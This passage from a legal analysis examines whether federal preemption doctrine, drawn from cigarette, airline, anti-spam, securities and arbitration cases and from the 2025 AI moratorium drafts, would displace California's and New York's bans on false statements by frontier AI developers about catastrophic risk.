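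That answer further weakens any defence of the false-statement bans that relies on their place in the business codes. The attorney general had issued his regulations under a consumer-protection statute and described the conduct as deceptive, but that did not make them general rules.

### Which cigarette rule the bans resemble

The bans resemble Maine's statute in what they prohibit. Stevens distinguished the Massachusetts rules from that statute partly because the rules did not prohibit "false or misleading statements", and the bans cover only such statements. His point about uniformity also helps the states, because a developer that told the truth would comply with every ban even if twenty states adopted one.

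The bans resemble the Massachusetts rules in whom and what they target. Maine's statute survived because its text did not mention smoking or health, whereas the risk limb mentions catastrophic risk and the framework limb mentions a document about that risk. The *Altria* majority also read "based on" as a but-for connection, meaning that the rule would not exist without the thing it is based on. Neither legislature would have written its ban without being worried about catastrophic risk.

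Suppose Congress copied the cigarette clause and barred states from imposing any requirement or prohibition based on catastrophic risk with respect to what AI developers tell the public. A developer then falsely announces that it tested whether a new model could help people make biological weapons. If the state sued under its general deception law, *Altria* would be a strong precedent in its favour. If it sued over the same statement under the false-statement ban, the developer could argue that the ban is based on catastrophic risk, and would probably win. The state would have to persuade the court that a ban on false statements about one subject still enforces the general duty not to deceive. *Cipollone* and *Altria* do not rule out that argument, because no plaintiff in either case relied on such a statute, but Stevens repeatedly described the duty he was protecting as general.

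Thomas's objection has some force here, since it seems arbitrary to punish a lie under one law but not another. His own test would remove this inconsistency by defeating both suits, because each would punish the developer for what it said about catastrophic risk. Under that test, it would not matter that the bans apply only to AI developers, and the states could not avoid preemption by suing under general law instead.

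The Massachusetts rules may be an even closer match if a federal law uses the words "generally applicable". O'Connor applied the phrase to rules that treat the regulated product on equal terms with others, but the bans treat frontier developers differently from carmakers and even from smaller AI companies. A state would have to argue that the phrase is looser in the new law and covers, for example, any rule whose substance applies across the economy.

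One passage in *Cipollone* supports applying the bans to statements made to state agencies, where general deception law is weakest. The cigarette clause covered only advertising and promotion, so Stevens wrote that a state could still punish a company for failing to disclose facts about smoking to a state agency. Scalia called such claims "somewhat fanciful" and imagined a law requiring manufacturers to report their products' hazards to a public health agency. SB 53 imposes a similar duty by requiring confidential summaries to be sent to the Office of Emergency Services. A federal clause limited to advertising would leave California free to punish lies in those summaries, but a clause covering all regulation of AI development would not.

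### Airline fares and frequent-flyer miles

Before 1978, a federal board regulated air fares and could act against deceptive practices by airlines, while states enforced their own deception laws. A saving clause provided that nothing in the federal statute would "abridge or alter" existing remedies. Congress deregulated fares in 1978 and barred states from enforcing any law "relating to rates, routes, or services" of an airline. It kept the saving clause and the federal power over deceptive practices, which later passed to the Department of Transportation.

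In 1987 the National Association of Attorneys General adopted detailed guidelines on fare advertising and frequent-flyer programmes. The association said it was creating no new law, only explaining how existing deception statutes applied to airlines. The Department of Transportation and the FTC objected. Seven states nevertheless warned the airlines that hiding surcharges was deceptive, and Texas gave several airlines formal notice that it would sue. The airlines sued first, in federal court, and won at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc* (1992).

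Scalia, writing for five of the eight participating justices, read "relating to" as covering any state enforcement with a connection with, or reference to, fares, routes or services. The guidelines mentioned fares throughout, and the disclosures they required would affect how airlines could market tickets, and so what they charged. Texas's lawyer, Stephen Gardner, had argued that Congress never meant to take away the state's traditional power over deceptive airline advertising, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript. Texas also argued that the preemption clause covered only laws written specifically for airlines. Scalia called this an "utterly irrational loophole", because a state could interfere with deregulation just as easily by applying a general law to airlines. He treated the saving clause as a leftover from the earlier regime and held that a general clause about remedies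 could not override a specific one about preemption.

If a federal AI law exempted generally applicable laws, its text would contain the distinction that Texas asked the Court to infer. Scalia's objection would then have little force, since Congress may draw a line that a judge finds irrational. But under his reading of the saving clause, an old provision preserving state remedies did not protect deception law once Congress added a broad override, so states would want the exception written into the override itself.

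The Court used the federal regulator's power over deception differently in the two industries. In *Cipollone*, Stevens cited the FTC's reserved power as a sign that Congress did not mean to protect fraud, so state fraud suits could continue. Scalia answered in his separate opinion that if Congress needed to exempt the FTC, the preemption clause must otherwise have covered deception. In *Morales*, Scalia noted that the ruling did not license airlines to lie, because the Department of Transportation could still stop misleading advertisements. He offered this as reassurance, but the decision rested mainly on the words "relating to". If a federal AI law gave an agency power over false safety claims, either side could cite that power to argue that state deception law survives or that it is preempted.

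Stevens dissented in *Morales*, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Blackmun. Federal and state power over deceptive airline advertising had coexisted for decades, and he saw no evidence that Congress meant to end that arrangement when it deregulated prices. He also doubted that rules against misleading advertisements would significantly affect fares. As the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* notes, the majority did accept that some state laws affect airlines in "too tenuous, remote, or peripheral a manner" for federal law to displace them.

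American Airlines changed its frequent-flyer programme to restrict the seats and dates available for award travel, even for miles that members had already earned. Members sued for breach of contract and under the Illinois Consumer Fraud Act. The Illinois Supreme Court let their claims for money proceed because it considered such programmes peripheral to an airline's operation. In *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that federal law preempted the consumer-fraud claim, even though the claim rested on an ordinary statute rather than guidelines written by attorneys general. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that such a statute allows a state to police how airlines market themselves, which Congress had left to the airlines.

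In American Airlines v. Wolens, Justice Ginsburg let the contract claim go forward because a court enforcing a contract holds the airline to terms it set itself. The Department of Transportation could investigate deception but had no means of settling contract disputes, so customers would otherwise have had nowhere to take them. In a separate opinion, available from the O'Connor Institute, Justice O'Connor would have barred every claim because she considered contract law to be state law too. Justice Stevens would have allowed the fraud claim as well, because he saw no reason to treat a duty not to defraud passengers as more closely related to fares than a duty to keep a promise.

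California could use Ginsburg's reasoning to defend the part of its ban that covers frameworks, since each developer sets the terms of its own framework. The express-warranty ruling in *Cipollone* supports the same argument. But both decisions concerned commitments that companies had volunteered to their customers, whereas SB 53 makes the framework compulsory and lets the attorney general collect a penalty without being party to any agreement. A customer whose contract incorporated the framework would have a stronger case than the state.

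| State rule | Applies only to one industry? | What it prohibited | Federal clause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey fraud law (*Cipollone*) | No | False statements of material fact | "based on" | Survived |
| Maine's deception statute (*Altria*) | No | Deceptive practices | "based on" | Survived |
| Massachusetts tobacco rules (*Reilly*) | Yes | Cigarette advertising in certain places, true or false | "based on" | Preempted |
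| Attorneys general's airline guidelines (*Morales*) | Yes | Misleading fare advertising, including missing disclosures | "relating to" | Preempted |
| Illinois Consumer Fraud Act (*Wolens*) | No | Deceptive practices | "relating to" | Preempted |
| False-statement bans | Yes | False or misleading safety statements | None enacted | Undecided |

None of these cases applied a "based on" clause to a rule that covered one industry and prohibited only deception. The airline guidelines come closest, and Stevens described them in *Altria* as "industry-specific directives", grouping them with the Massachusetts rules. But the guidelines also specified what advertisements had to disclose, and the bans do not.

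### The presumption against preemption

In both cigarette cases, Stevens relied on the presumption against preemption, under which courts assume that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless that is its "clear and manifest purpose", a phrase from a 1947 decision on grain warehouses. He wrote in *Altria* that when a preemption clause has two plausible readings, courts ordinarily choose the one that leaves state law standing. He added that the presumption has particular force in fields that states have long regulated, including advertising.

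Scalia objected in *Cipollone* that the presumption against preemption made no sense once Congress had written an express preemption clause, because Congress had then plainly decided to preempt something and courts only had to read the words in their ordinary sense. Thomas repeated the point in *Altria* and listed decisions since 1992 in which the Court had interpreted express clauses without mentioning the presumption.

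Thomas's view prevailed in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016). Puerto Rico had passed a law letting its public utilities restructure their debts. Writing for a five-justice majority, Thomas held that the law was preempted by a clause in the federal Bankruptcy Code that bars states from enacting certain debt-restructuring laws. He stated that when a federal statute has an express preemption clause, the Court applies no presumption against preemption and looks to the clause's plain wording.

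*Altria*'s reading of the cigarette clause still binds lower courts, but *Franklin* removed one reason to read a new clause the same way. If a federal AI law barred state rules "based on" catastrophic risk, California could no longer count on the presumption against preemption to resolve an ambiguity in its favor. It would have to show that the ordinary meaning of those words does not cover a ban on lying about catastrophic risk, which is hard when the ban uses the same term. The presumption still matters for implied preemption, where there is no clause to interpret.

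Lower courts have disagreed about *Franklin*. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, followed it in *Connell v. Lima Corporate* (2021), a case about a hip implant. The Fifth Circuit followed it in *Dialysis Newco v. Community Health Systems* (2019), a case about employee benefit plans. The Third Circuit kept the presumption against preemption in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), another hip-implant case, reasoning that *Franklin* did not concern a field that states had historically governed. If other courts took the Third Circuit's view, the states would argue that deceptive business practices are such a field. A developer would answer that frontier AI safety is a new subject and that reports to a state emergency office are not advertising.

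The choice of court could therefore matter. An attorney general would probably sue in state court, where judges need not follow the federal appeals court's view of the presumption. A developer threatened with an imminent lawsuit could first ask a federal judge for an injunction, as the airlines did in *Morales*.

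## State rules on junk e-mail and arbitration that name what they regulate

The CAN-SPAM Act, the federal law on commercial e-mail, has an exception for state rules that single out one subject and forbid only lying about it, which the cigarette and airline statutes lacked. Judges have disagreed for twenty years about how far that exception reaches. By contrast, the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes courts enforce agreements to settle disputes before a private arbitrator, preserves state contract rules only if they apply to contracts in general. A rule written for arbitration clauses therefore fails even if it is fair and sensible.

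### The CAN-SPAM Act's exception for falsity

When Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, many states already had differing laws against junk e-mail. An e-mail address does not reveal where its owner lives, so an honest advertiser could not easily tell which state's law to obey. Congress therefore set one national standard and displaced most of the state laws. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7707, the Act supersedes state laws written expressly to regulate commercial e-mail. It spares them "to the extent that any such statute" or rule "prohibits falsity or deception" in a commercial message or anything attached to it.

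The words "any such statute" refer back to laws that expressly regulate commercial e-mail. A state law that applies only to e-mail advertisers therefore survives to the extent that it forbids lying. A separate paragraph preserves state laws "that are not specific to electronic mail", such as trespass, contract and tort law, and other state laws to the extent that they relate to fraud or computer crime.

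A developer could use CAN-SPAM's structure against the false-statement bans if a federal AI law spared only generally applicable law. The developer could argue that if an e-mail-specific ban on lying counted as a general law because lying is unlawful in every trade, Congress would not have needed the exception for falsity. California and New York could answer that drafters often write overlapping exceptions out of caution, and that CAN-SPAM's mention of fraud already overlaps with its exception for falsity.

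The phrase "to the extent" also lets part of a state law survive. A Senate committee report on the bill explained that federal law would preempt a state law requiring labels or specified content in e-mails, but not one prohibiting deceptive subject lines. If Congress treated SB 53 the same way, it would preempt the duties to publish a framework and a transparency report but leave the ban on misdescribing them in place. The committee thought that state bans on fraud did not threaten a uniform national standard, because a legitimate business would not deceive people anyway. Justice Stevens had reasoned similarly about cigarette advertising.

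### How closely a state law must resemble fraud

Cruise.com, a subsidiary of the travel agency Omega World Travel, sent eleven advertisements to an e-mail address belonging to Mummagraphics, a web business in Oklahoma. Mummagraphics' president, Mark Mumma, refused to click the unsubscribe link and threatened to sue for at least $150,000 unless he received a $6,250 settlement. He complained that the messages wrongly stated that the recipient had signed up, included an unrelated domain name in their headers and had a return address that was out of use. But each message named Cruise.com, linked to its website and gave a toll-free telephone number. Oklahoma law prohibited e-mails that the sender knew, or had reason to know, misrepresented any information about their origin.

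The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, rejected the claim in *Omega World Travel, Inc. v. Mummagraphics, Inc.* (2006). Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson noted that "falsity" can mean either simple error or deceit. Because Congress had paired the word with "deception", he read it as referring to "traditionally tortious or wrongful conduct", the sort of wrong people have long been able to sue over. The Act's own rules on false headers and subject lines also required the falsehood to be material. If states could punish trivial mistakes, senders who did not know where their recipients lived would have to follow the strictest state's law, and the exception would defeat the purpose of a national standard.

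Wilkinson also noted that the Oklahoma statute, unlike common-law fraud, did not require a material falsehood, a victim who relied on it, or a sender who knew the truth or was reckless about it and meant the recipient to act on the falsehood. Reading this list as requirements, some trial judges held that a state e-mail law survives only if it demands all the elements of fraud. Judge William Alsup, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, disagreed. *Expansive Preemption of State Anti-Spam Laws Is Curtailed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes him as saying that the Fourth Circuit had "merely held" that states could not impose liability for immaterial errors.

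The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, adopted Wilkinson's reading in *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* (2009). James Gordon had held no job since at least 2004 and lived on settlements from suing e-mail marketers. His "clients" forwarded junk mail to him in batches of 10,000 to 50,000 messages. He sued the marketing company Virtumundo under Washington State's Commercial Electronic Mail Act, which prohibits messages that misrepresent or obscure their origin. He complained that addresses such as "CriminalJustice@vm-mail.com" did not name the company, although anyone could look up who owned the domain. He admitted that the messages had not misled him.

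The court held that Gordon complained at most of incomplete information. If Washington law required advertisers to put their names in the "from" line, that requirement was a labelling rule, which federal law preempts. The court added in a footnote that CAN-SPAM does not generally preempt claims under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, which covers every trade. Gordon's claim under that act still failed to the extent that it rested on violations of the e-mail statute. The Fourth Circuit had treated Oklahoma's consumer law the same way. A claim under California's Unfair Competition Law that borrowed a preempted ban would probably fail for the same reason.

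*Gordon* left open whether a state could punish a material lie that no one had believed. In *Hypertouch v. ValueClick* (2011), a California appeals court decided that it could. Hypertouch, an e-mail provider, had sued the marketing company ValueClick under a California statute on deceptive commercial e-mail, and the trial judge had ruled against Hypertouch because it could not prove every element of fraud. The appeals court reversed, holding that CAN-SPAM's exception preserves state laws against material falsity or deception even if they do not require plaintiffs to prove every element of common-law fraud.

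The preemption question returned after April 2025, when the Washington Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Old Navy* that the state's act covers any false or misleading information in a subject line, not only information that disguises an advertisement. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation* that plaintiffs filed 105 lawsuits in the following year. These lawyers, who defend retailers in more than a dozen of the cases, also reported that Washington's federal trial courts had uniformly refused to find the claims preempted.

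One of those refusals involved Nike, which had e-mailed Harrison Ma about a sale in June 2022 with the subject line "2 days only: Save up to 50%" and then extended the sale. Ma did not claim to have read the messages or bought anything because of them. In the Western District of Washington's *Harrison Ma v. Nike, Inc* (2026), Judge James Robart let him sue anyway. He reasoned that Congress would have written "fraud" in the exception if it had meant only fraud, since it used that word in the next subsection. He also quoted an earlier California federal decision that compared deception without a deceived victim to attempted fraud.

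Another federal judge agreed in February 2026, in *Shahpur v. Ulta Salon, Cosmetics & Fragrance, Inc.* in the Eastern District of Washington. She also rejected conflict preemption, because a retailer could obey both laws and Congress had expressly left room for states to act against deceptive e-mail. In September, a federal judge in Indiana also upheld that state's anti-spam law against a preemption challenge, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Email Subject Line Litigation Update* (2026).

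Judges have been less receptive to claims when the alleged falsehood is trivial or vague. In *Silverstein v. Keynetics, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a California claim because the domain name in the disputed e-mails was not materially false or misleading. According to Legal 500's *SPAM CLAIM GOES BLURRY* (2026), a federal judge in California dismissed a claim in October over an advertisement for "Rx glasses starting at $95". The customer had called the offer illusory without explaining what happened when she clicked on it. In another case that year, the plaintiffs said that an advertised discount disappeared after they clicked, and their claim survived.

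The retailers' argument that a victim must have relied on the lie is before the Ninth Circuit in *Montes v. Penney OpCo*. Mondaq's *Washington CEMA Claims* says the pending appeal could end many of the lawsuits. Meanwhile, Washington's legislature has brought its statute closer to fraud law. Since 11 June 2026, the act has required clearer proof of what the sender knew, and the penalty has fallen from $500 to $100 per violation.

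### The bans under each reading of the exception

If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers except to the extent that a state law "prohibits falsity or deception", the bans would have a good chance of surviving. *Omega* held that liability for immaterial errors was preempted, and both bans cover only materially false or misleading statements. The bans would fit *Hypertouch* almost perfectly, because the California court required materiality but not the other elements of fraud.

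The bans also resemble the federal e-mail rules on state of mind. CAN-SPAM prohibits a subject line likely to mislead a reasonable recipient about a material fact if the sender knew this, or if the circumstances fairly implied that it knew. The bans' good-faith exemption has much the same effect, because a company can be liable without proof that it intended to lie, but not for a careful, honest mistake. The Fourth Circuit judged the Oklahoma law partly by comparing it with CAN-SPAM's standards, and the bans would do well in a similar comparison.

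However, the bans would fail if a court required every element of fraud, because neither requires anyone to have relied on the false statement or suffered a loss. Their best defence would be that reliance and loss serve to identify who deserves compensation. In the e-mail cases, private plaintiffs wanted money for messages that had not fooled them, and the Ninth Circuit was openly impatient with Gordon's litigation business. A ruling for the retailer in *Montes* would help developers, but a state could argue that it concerned private claims for damages, which neither ban allows.

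*Gordon* poses a more practical difficulty when a statement misleads by omission. A developer might publish accurate results from five safety tests and leave out a sixth, in which its model helped a tester plan a cyberattack. The developer would call this incomplete information and say that the state was using the ban to dictate the report's contents. The state would reply that the five results were a half-truth, which fraud law has long treated as deception. The state would have the better argument if the developer presented the five tests as the whole evaluation, but the developer would be closer to Virtumundo's position if it described them as a selection.

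It is also somewhat unclear whether "traditionally tortious or wrongful conduct" covers lies told only to officials. A false summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services would rarely support a lawsuit for fraud, but a court could still call the conduct traditionally wrongful, since Congress has long made it a crime to lie to federal officials. The outcome would depend on whether judges gave more weight to "tortious" or to "wrongful". A federal exception limited to deception of consumers would rule out the argument that such lies are covered.

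The judges in *Omega* and *Gordon* both began from the presumption against preemption and then relied heavily on Congress's wish for a national standard. In *Franklin*, the Supreme Court has since told courts to rely on the clause's plain wording instead. That usually hurts the states, but it may help them here, because the ordinary meaning of "falsity" doesn't require a victim.

### Securities fraud

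Congress has also preserved subject-specific deception law in the securities market. Since 1996, 15 U.S.C. 77r has barred states from requiring the registration of many securities, including those listed on national exchanges, and from imposing their own conditions on the documents used to sell them. Section 77r(c) still lets state securities regulators investigate and bring enforcement actions over "fraud or deceit", under laws that apply only to securities. New York's Martin Act, which is part of the same General Business Law as the RAISE ban, allows the attorney general to sue over securities fraud without proving that the seller intended to deceive or that an investor relied on the deception. An AI exception modelled on section 77r(c) would suit the false-statement bans well, since they are also specialised statutes with public enforcers.

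An exception for "fraud or deceit" would be narrower on its face than one for "falsity or deception", so a developer could revive the argument about reliance and injury. State regulators must also act consistently with the rest of section 77r, so they cannot use a fraud case to bring back the registration rules that Congress displaced. If a federal law displaced the duty to publish a safety framework, a developer might similarly argue that a suit over misstatements about the framework indirectly restored that duty. Whether it did would depend on what the state demanded, since a penalty for a false statement about a framework leaves the company free to have no framework, but a court order to publish a fuller one does not.

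### Montana's notice rule

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes written arbitration agreements enforceable, except on grounds that exist "for the revocation of any contract". A state can refuse to enforce an arbitration clause because of fraud or duress, since those defences also apply to leases and loans, but it cannot create a defence that applies only to arbitration clauses.

Paul Casarotto, who ran a Subway sandwich shop in Great Falls, Montana, sued the company that had sold him the franchise. His contract contained an arbitration clause in ordinary type on page nine. Montana law made such a clause unenforceable unless the contract's first page carried a notice of it in underlined capital letters, and the Montana Supreme Court let him stay in court. It reasoned that the notice rule was compatible with the Federal Arbitration Act because the rule only ensured that people knew what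 they were signing.

In *Doctor's Associates v. Casarotto* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to one. Justice Ginsburg wrote that courts may not invalidate arbitration agreements under state laws that apply only to arbitration provisions. Montana had no similar first-page rule for contracts in general, and the rule's good purpose did not exempt it from preemption. Justice Thomas dissented because he believed the Federal Arbitration Act did not apply in state courts.

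Under an exception worded like this one, a developer challenging the false-statement bans would hardly need to discuss whether they are reasonable. The bans apply only to frontier developers, just as the Montana rule applied only to contracts with an arbitration clause. It would not help that the bans prohibit only lying, since Montana's duty to give clear notice was also unobjectionable.

California and New York would have one serious reply, based on the Arbitration Act's reference to "grounds" rather than statutes. Their bans rest on deception, a ground that applies to every business. If Montana had passed a statute declaring arbitration clauses obtained by fraud void, a judge would probably refuse to enforce such a clause, because general contract law makes it voidable even without the statute. By analogy, the states could defend their bans as restatements of general deception law for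 one industry.

But that argument works only where the ban repeats what general law already provides. It would save the ban for public safety reports but not for confidential summaries or testimony. An exception for state laws against false statements could therefore save the bans, while an exception for generally applicable laws would probably save only the part states need least, because general law already covers it. Most federal AI proposals favour wording about generally applicable laws, which explains why a state might be tempted to redraft.

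### Kentucky's neutral rule and a neutral ban

Kentucky's highest court tried a rule that did not mention arbitration. Beverly Wellner and Janis Clark each used a power of attorney, which authorises one person to act for another, to move a relative into a Kindred nursing home and sign an agreement to arbitrate any dispute. After the relatives died, the families sued over their care. The court held that a representative could not give up someone's right to a judge or jury unless the power of attorney expressly allowed it. It based the rule on the special status of jury trial in the state's constitution.

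The families argued that this rule was general because it could also protect other fundamental rights. In *Kindred Nursing Centers v. Clark* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the Arbitration Act also displaces any rule that "covertly accomplishes the same objective" by disfavouring contracts that happen to have the defining features of arbitration agreements, such as giving up a jury trial. She also noted that Kentucky's constitution protects property rights, yet the state's court had not suggested that a representative needed express permission to sell someone's furniture.

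A legislature could follow Kentucky's example and delete every reference to AI from its false-statement ban. The ban might instead cover "any developer of a computational system" above 10^26 operations and keep the same weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in its definition of catastrophic risk. Under *Kindred*, that law would easily count as singling out AI, because the computing threshold is the defining feature of a frontier developer and the law would still reach the same handful of companies.

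A more serious redraft would forbid any company to make a materially false or misleading statement about a risk that its products or operations could kill more than 50 people, or about how it manages that risk. The rule would apply equally to chemical plants, dam operators, vaccine laboratories and AI companies. It would pass *Casarotto*, and it would probably pass *Kindred* if the state meant to enforce it. Judging by Kagan's comparison with furniture sales, a developer would probably look at whether the attorney general had ever used the law against companies outside AI, and whether legislators had called it a replacement for the preempted ban. A state that sued only AI companies under a neutral law would invite the same suspicion as the attorneys general who applied general deception statutes to airline fares.

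How much that suspicion would matter depends on the federal law. Congress passed the Arbitration Act because courts had long been hostile to arbitration, so judges look behind the wording of state rules for signs of it. Congress might have no comparable purpose in an AI statute that exempted generally applicable laws from preemption, and a court could then ask only whether the state law, as written, covered other industries. *Altria*, which judged Maine's statute by its text, supports that approach. A developer would cite *Kindred* and argue that an exception for general laws is worthless if a state can satisfy it by changing the wording of its law.

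The framework limb would be harder to redraft neutrally than the risk limb because it concerns a document that SB 53 and RAISE define in AI-specific terms. A neutral version would have to prohibit false statements about compliance with any published safety protocol, including those of airlines, hospitals and food producers. General deception law already covers most such claims made to customers, so the new law would mainly add statements to officials. New York repealed a similar expansion of its general deception law in March 2026. A state that wanted a general ban would also have to win over the industries that SB 53 and RAISE left alone.

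## The 2025 moratorium and its exceptions

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The vote was 215 to 214, according to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The governors of California and New York had not yet signed the false-statement bans into law, but the moratorium made no exception for later statutes. Had it become law, Governor Newsom could still have signed SB 53 that September, but California's attorney general could not have enforced any part the moratorium covered.

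### Regulating models or regulating speech

The moratorium, as it appears in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), provided that no state could enforce a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce". It defined an AI model as "a software component of an information system" that uses machine learning or similar techniques to turn inputs into outputs.

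California could have started from that definition, since its ban does not tell anyone how to build or use software. If a developer's tests show that a new model can plan a serious cyberattack, the company can publish the finding and release the model the same day without breaking the ban. The state could also have cited a canon of interpretation called *ejusdem generis*, under which a general term at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific terms before it. "Otherwise regulating" follows "limiting" and "restricting", so it would cover only rules that hold models back in some similar way. The drafting history gives this argument modest support. The original version, as quoted in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), had only "regulating", and the House added the other two verbs shortly before the vote.

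A developer's best argument that the moratorium covers duties on companies comes from its exceptions. They refer to requirements that a law might impose "on" AI models, and the list includes documentation and civil liability. Software cannot write documents or pay damages, so the drafters must have meant to include duties that fall on companies. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) thought the moratorium would probably void a 2024 Utah law that made companies liable for AI-related consumer-protection violations. He relied partly on the words "civil liability." A penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement about a model is also civil liability.

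The developer has the slightly better argument. If the moratorium exempted every duty that applied to a company rather than to software, nearly every AI statute would be exempt, including SB 53's duty to publish a framework. A court could avoid that result and still exempt the ban on false statements by distinguishing rules against lying from rules about what companies do or disclose. The word "documentation" suggests that the House meant the moratorium to cover compulsory disclosure, but a developer can obey the ban without writing anything.

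Two narrower readings of the moratorium would not have helped the states. The R Street Institute, a think tank that supported a pause on state AI laws, thought in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that courts might resolve ambiguity by limiting the moratorium to laws with AI as their direct subject. Haykel considered a similar reading, which would cover a bill only if AI was its title or main focus, but thought it conflicted with the plain meaning. Either reading would still cover SB 53, which is titled the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The R Street argument also depended on the presumption against preemption, which many federal courts no longer apply to express preemption clauses.

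The states faced another difficulty, because the moratorium applied to "any law or regulation" while one of its exceptions applied to "any provision of a law or regulation". Courts often presume that different wording has a different meaning, so a developer could have argued that "law" meant a whole statute. On that reading, California could not have enforced any part of SB 53, including the ban, because the act's framework and reporting duties clearly regulate AI models. But the same reading would make an entire state budget act unenforceable if it contained one paragraph about AI. A court would more likely have judged each duty separately, as the Supreme Court did with each claim in *Cipollone*.

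The phrase "entered into interstate commerce" would have given the states a narrower argument about the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires. Those summaries cover a developer's internal use of its models, including some it may never release. Haykel relied on the same phrase when he judged that California's 2024 rules on state agencies' own use of generative AI would probably survive. A developer would answer that its staff and data centres are in several states, so even an unreleased model is part of interstate commerce. But the words "entered into" fit a sale or a release better than internal use. If a court agreed with the states, California could have punished lies about models used only inside the company, but perhaps not the same lies about models released to the public.

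### The exceptions in the House text

If a court had decided that the moratorium covered either ban, the state would have needed an exception. The House text exempted any provision "to the extent that the violation of such provision carries a criminal penalty", but neither ban carries one. A legislature could have met this exception by making a materially false safety statement a misdemeanour, even if the offence applied only to AI developers. The House text therefore gave states a reason to replace civil penalties with criminal ones. According to Haykel, the Senate's first version of the moratorium dropped this exception.

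The other exception set three conditions. First, the law's "primary purpose and effect" had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to simplify procedures such as permits in a way that helped people adopt it. Second, the law could not impose a substantive requirement on AI models unless the requirement came from federal law, or from a generally applicable law that imposed it "in the same manner" on non-AI systems with "comparable functions". Third, any fee or bond had to be reasonable, reflect costs and treat AI like comparable technology.

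The drafters joined the conditions with "and", so, read literally, the exception would have protected a generally applicable law only if its main purpose was to facilitate AI. No deception law has that purpose, so this part of the exception would have protected neither the bans nor ordinary deception law. Such laws could then have survived only if they did not "regulate" AI models.

Courts try not to read a clause in a way that leaves some of its words without effect. Under the literal reading, the reference to generally applicable law would have very little effect. It might protect a statute that speeds up permits for AI data centres and also applies the state's ordinary record-keeping rules to them. Haykel treated generally applicable law as a separate exception, and the R Street Institute described the paragraph as containing several exceptions. A court might have done the same, in effect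 reading "and" as "or".

The false-statement bans would have failed even on that more generous reading. Suppose a company sells conventional hacking software with no AI in it and falsely tells the public that the software could never disable a hospital network. The bans would not cover that company, but a frontier developer that made the same false claim about its model could violate them. The House condition ruled out this difference in treatment.

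A state might have replied that no conventional program does what a frontier model does, so there was nothing to compare it with. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* called the moratorium's reach "absolutely unclear", citing the comparison with systems that provide comparable functions. The definitions made that comparison harder still. They covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, and also many programs that use only statistics, which left less non-AI software for comparison. Even if the state had won this point, the requirement still had to come from a generally applicable law, and both bans name frontier developers.

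### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

The Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, turned the House's outright ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Its June draft dropped the comparison with non-AI systems and exempted requirements under "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", according to Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted clearer protection for state laws on child sexual abuse material and for her state's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorised commercial use of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz announced new wording.

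The new version cut the moratorium to five years and applied it to states that wanted a share of $500 million in AI funding, according to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*. California and New York might have kept their laws by declining the money. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed that states had a free choice and warned that the Commerce Secretary could force them to accept. The Senate prohibition used the same verbs as the House text, so the argument about models and speech would have been the same. The Institute for Law & AI concluded that private parties could probably enforce the prohibition. A developer sued under either state's ban on false statements could therefore have raised the moratorium in its defense without waiting for the Commerce Department to act.

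The new exception covered any "generally applicable law or regulation". After the words "such as", it listed laws "pertaining to unfair or deceptive acts or practices", according to the text Cantwell's office quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. The other examples were common law and laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. To qualify, a law also had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Arnold and Bullock (2025) thought the ELVIS Act would probably fail this test, in their LawAI commentary *The AI Moratorium*.

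California would have argued that Congress had settled the question by naming deception laws. Under the canon against surplusage, the new words must add something. Ordinary deception statutes were already generally applicable, so on this view the listing mattered only for laws whose status was in doubt, such as a deception rule written for one industry. California could also have argued that "pertaining to" is a broad phrase, much like the "relating to" that defeated the states in *Morales*, and that a ban on misleading statements, as ordinarily understood, pertains to deception. The list also included child online safety laws, which are mostly aimed at online platforms. Their inclusion suggests that a law could be "generally applicable" without covering every trade. The Hill described the listed categories as "new exemptions", as a reader might first understand them.

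A developer would have replied that "such as" introduces examples of a category and does not enlarge it. A tenant whose lease allows "small pets, such as dogs" cannot keep a Great Dane, and a deception law would likewise have to be generally applicable to qualify. The surplusage canon also works against California, because if every law pertaining to deception qualified, the words "generally applicable" would have no effect on deception laws. The developer could also cite *noscitur a sociis*, the canon that words take meaning from their neighbours. The June draft had already used "such as" to introduce common law, a very general body of law, and the compromise put deception law in the same list. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the listed categories as particular types of generally applicable law, and Arnold and Bullock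 understood them the same way.

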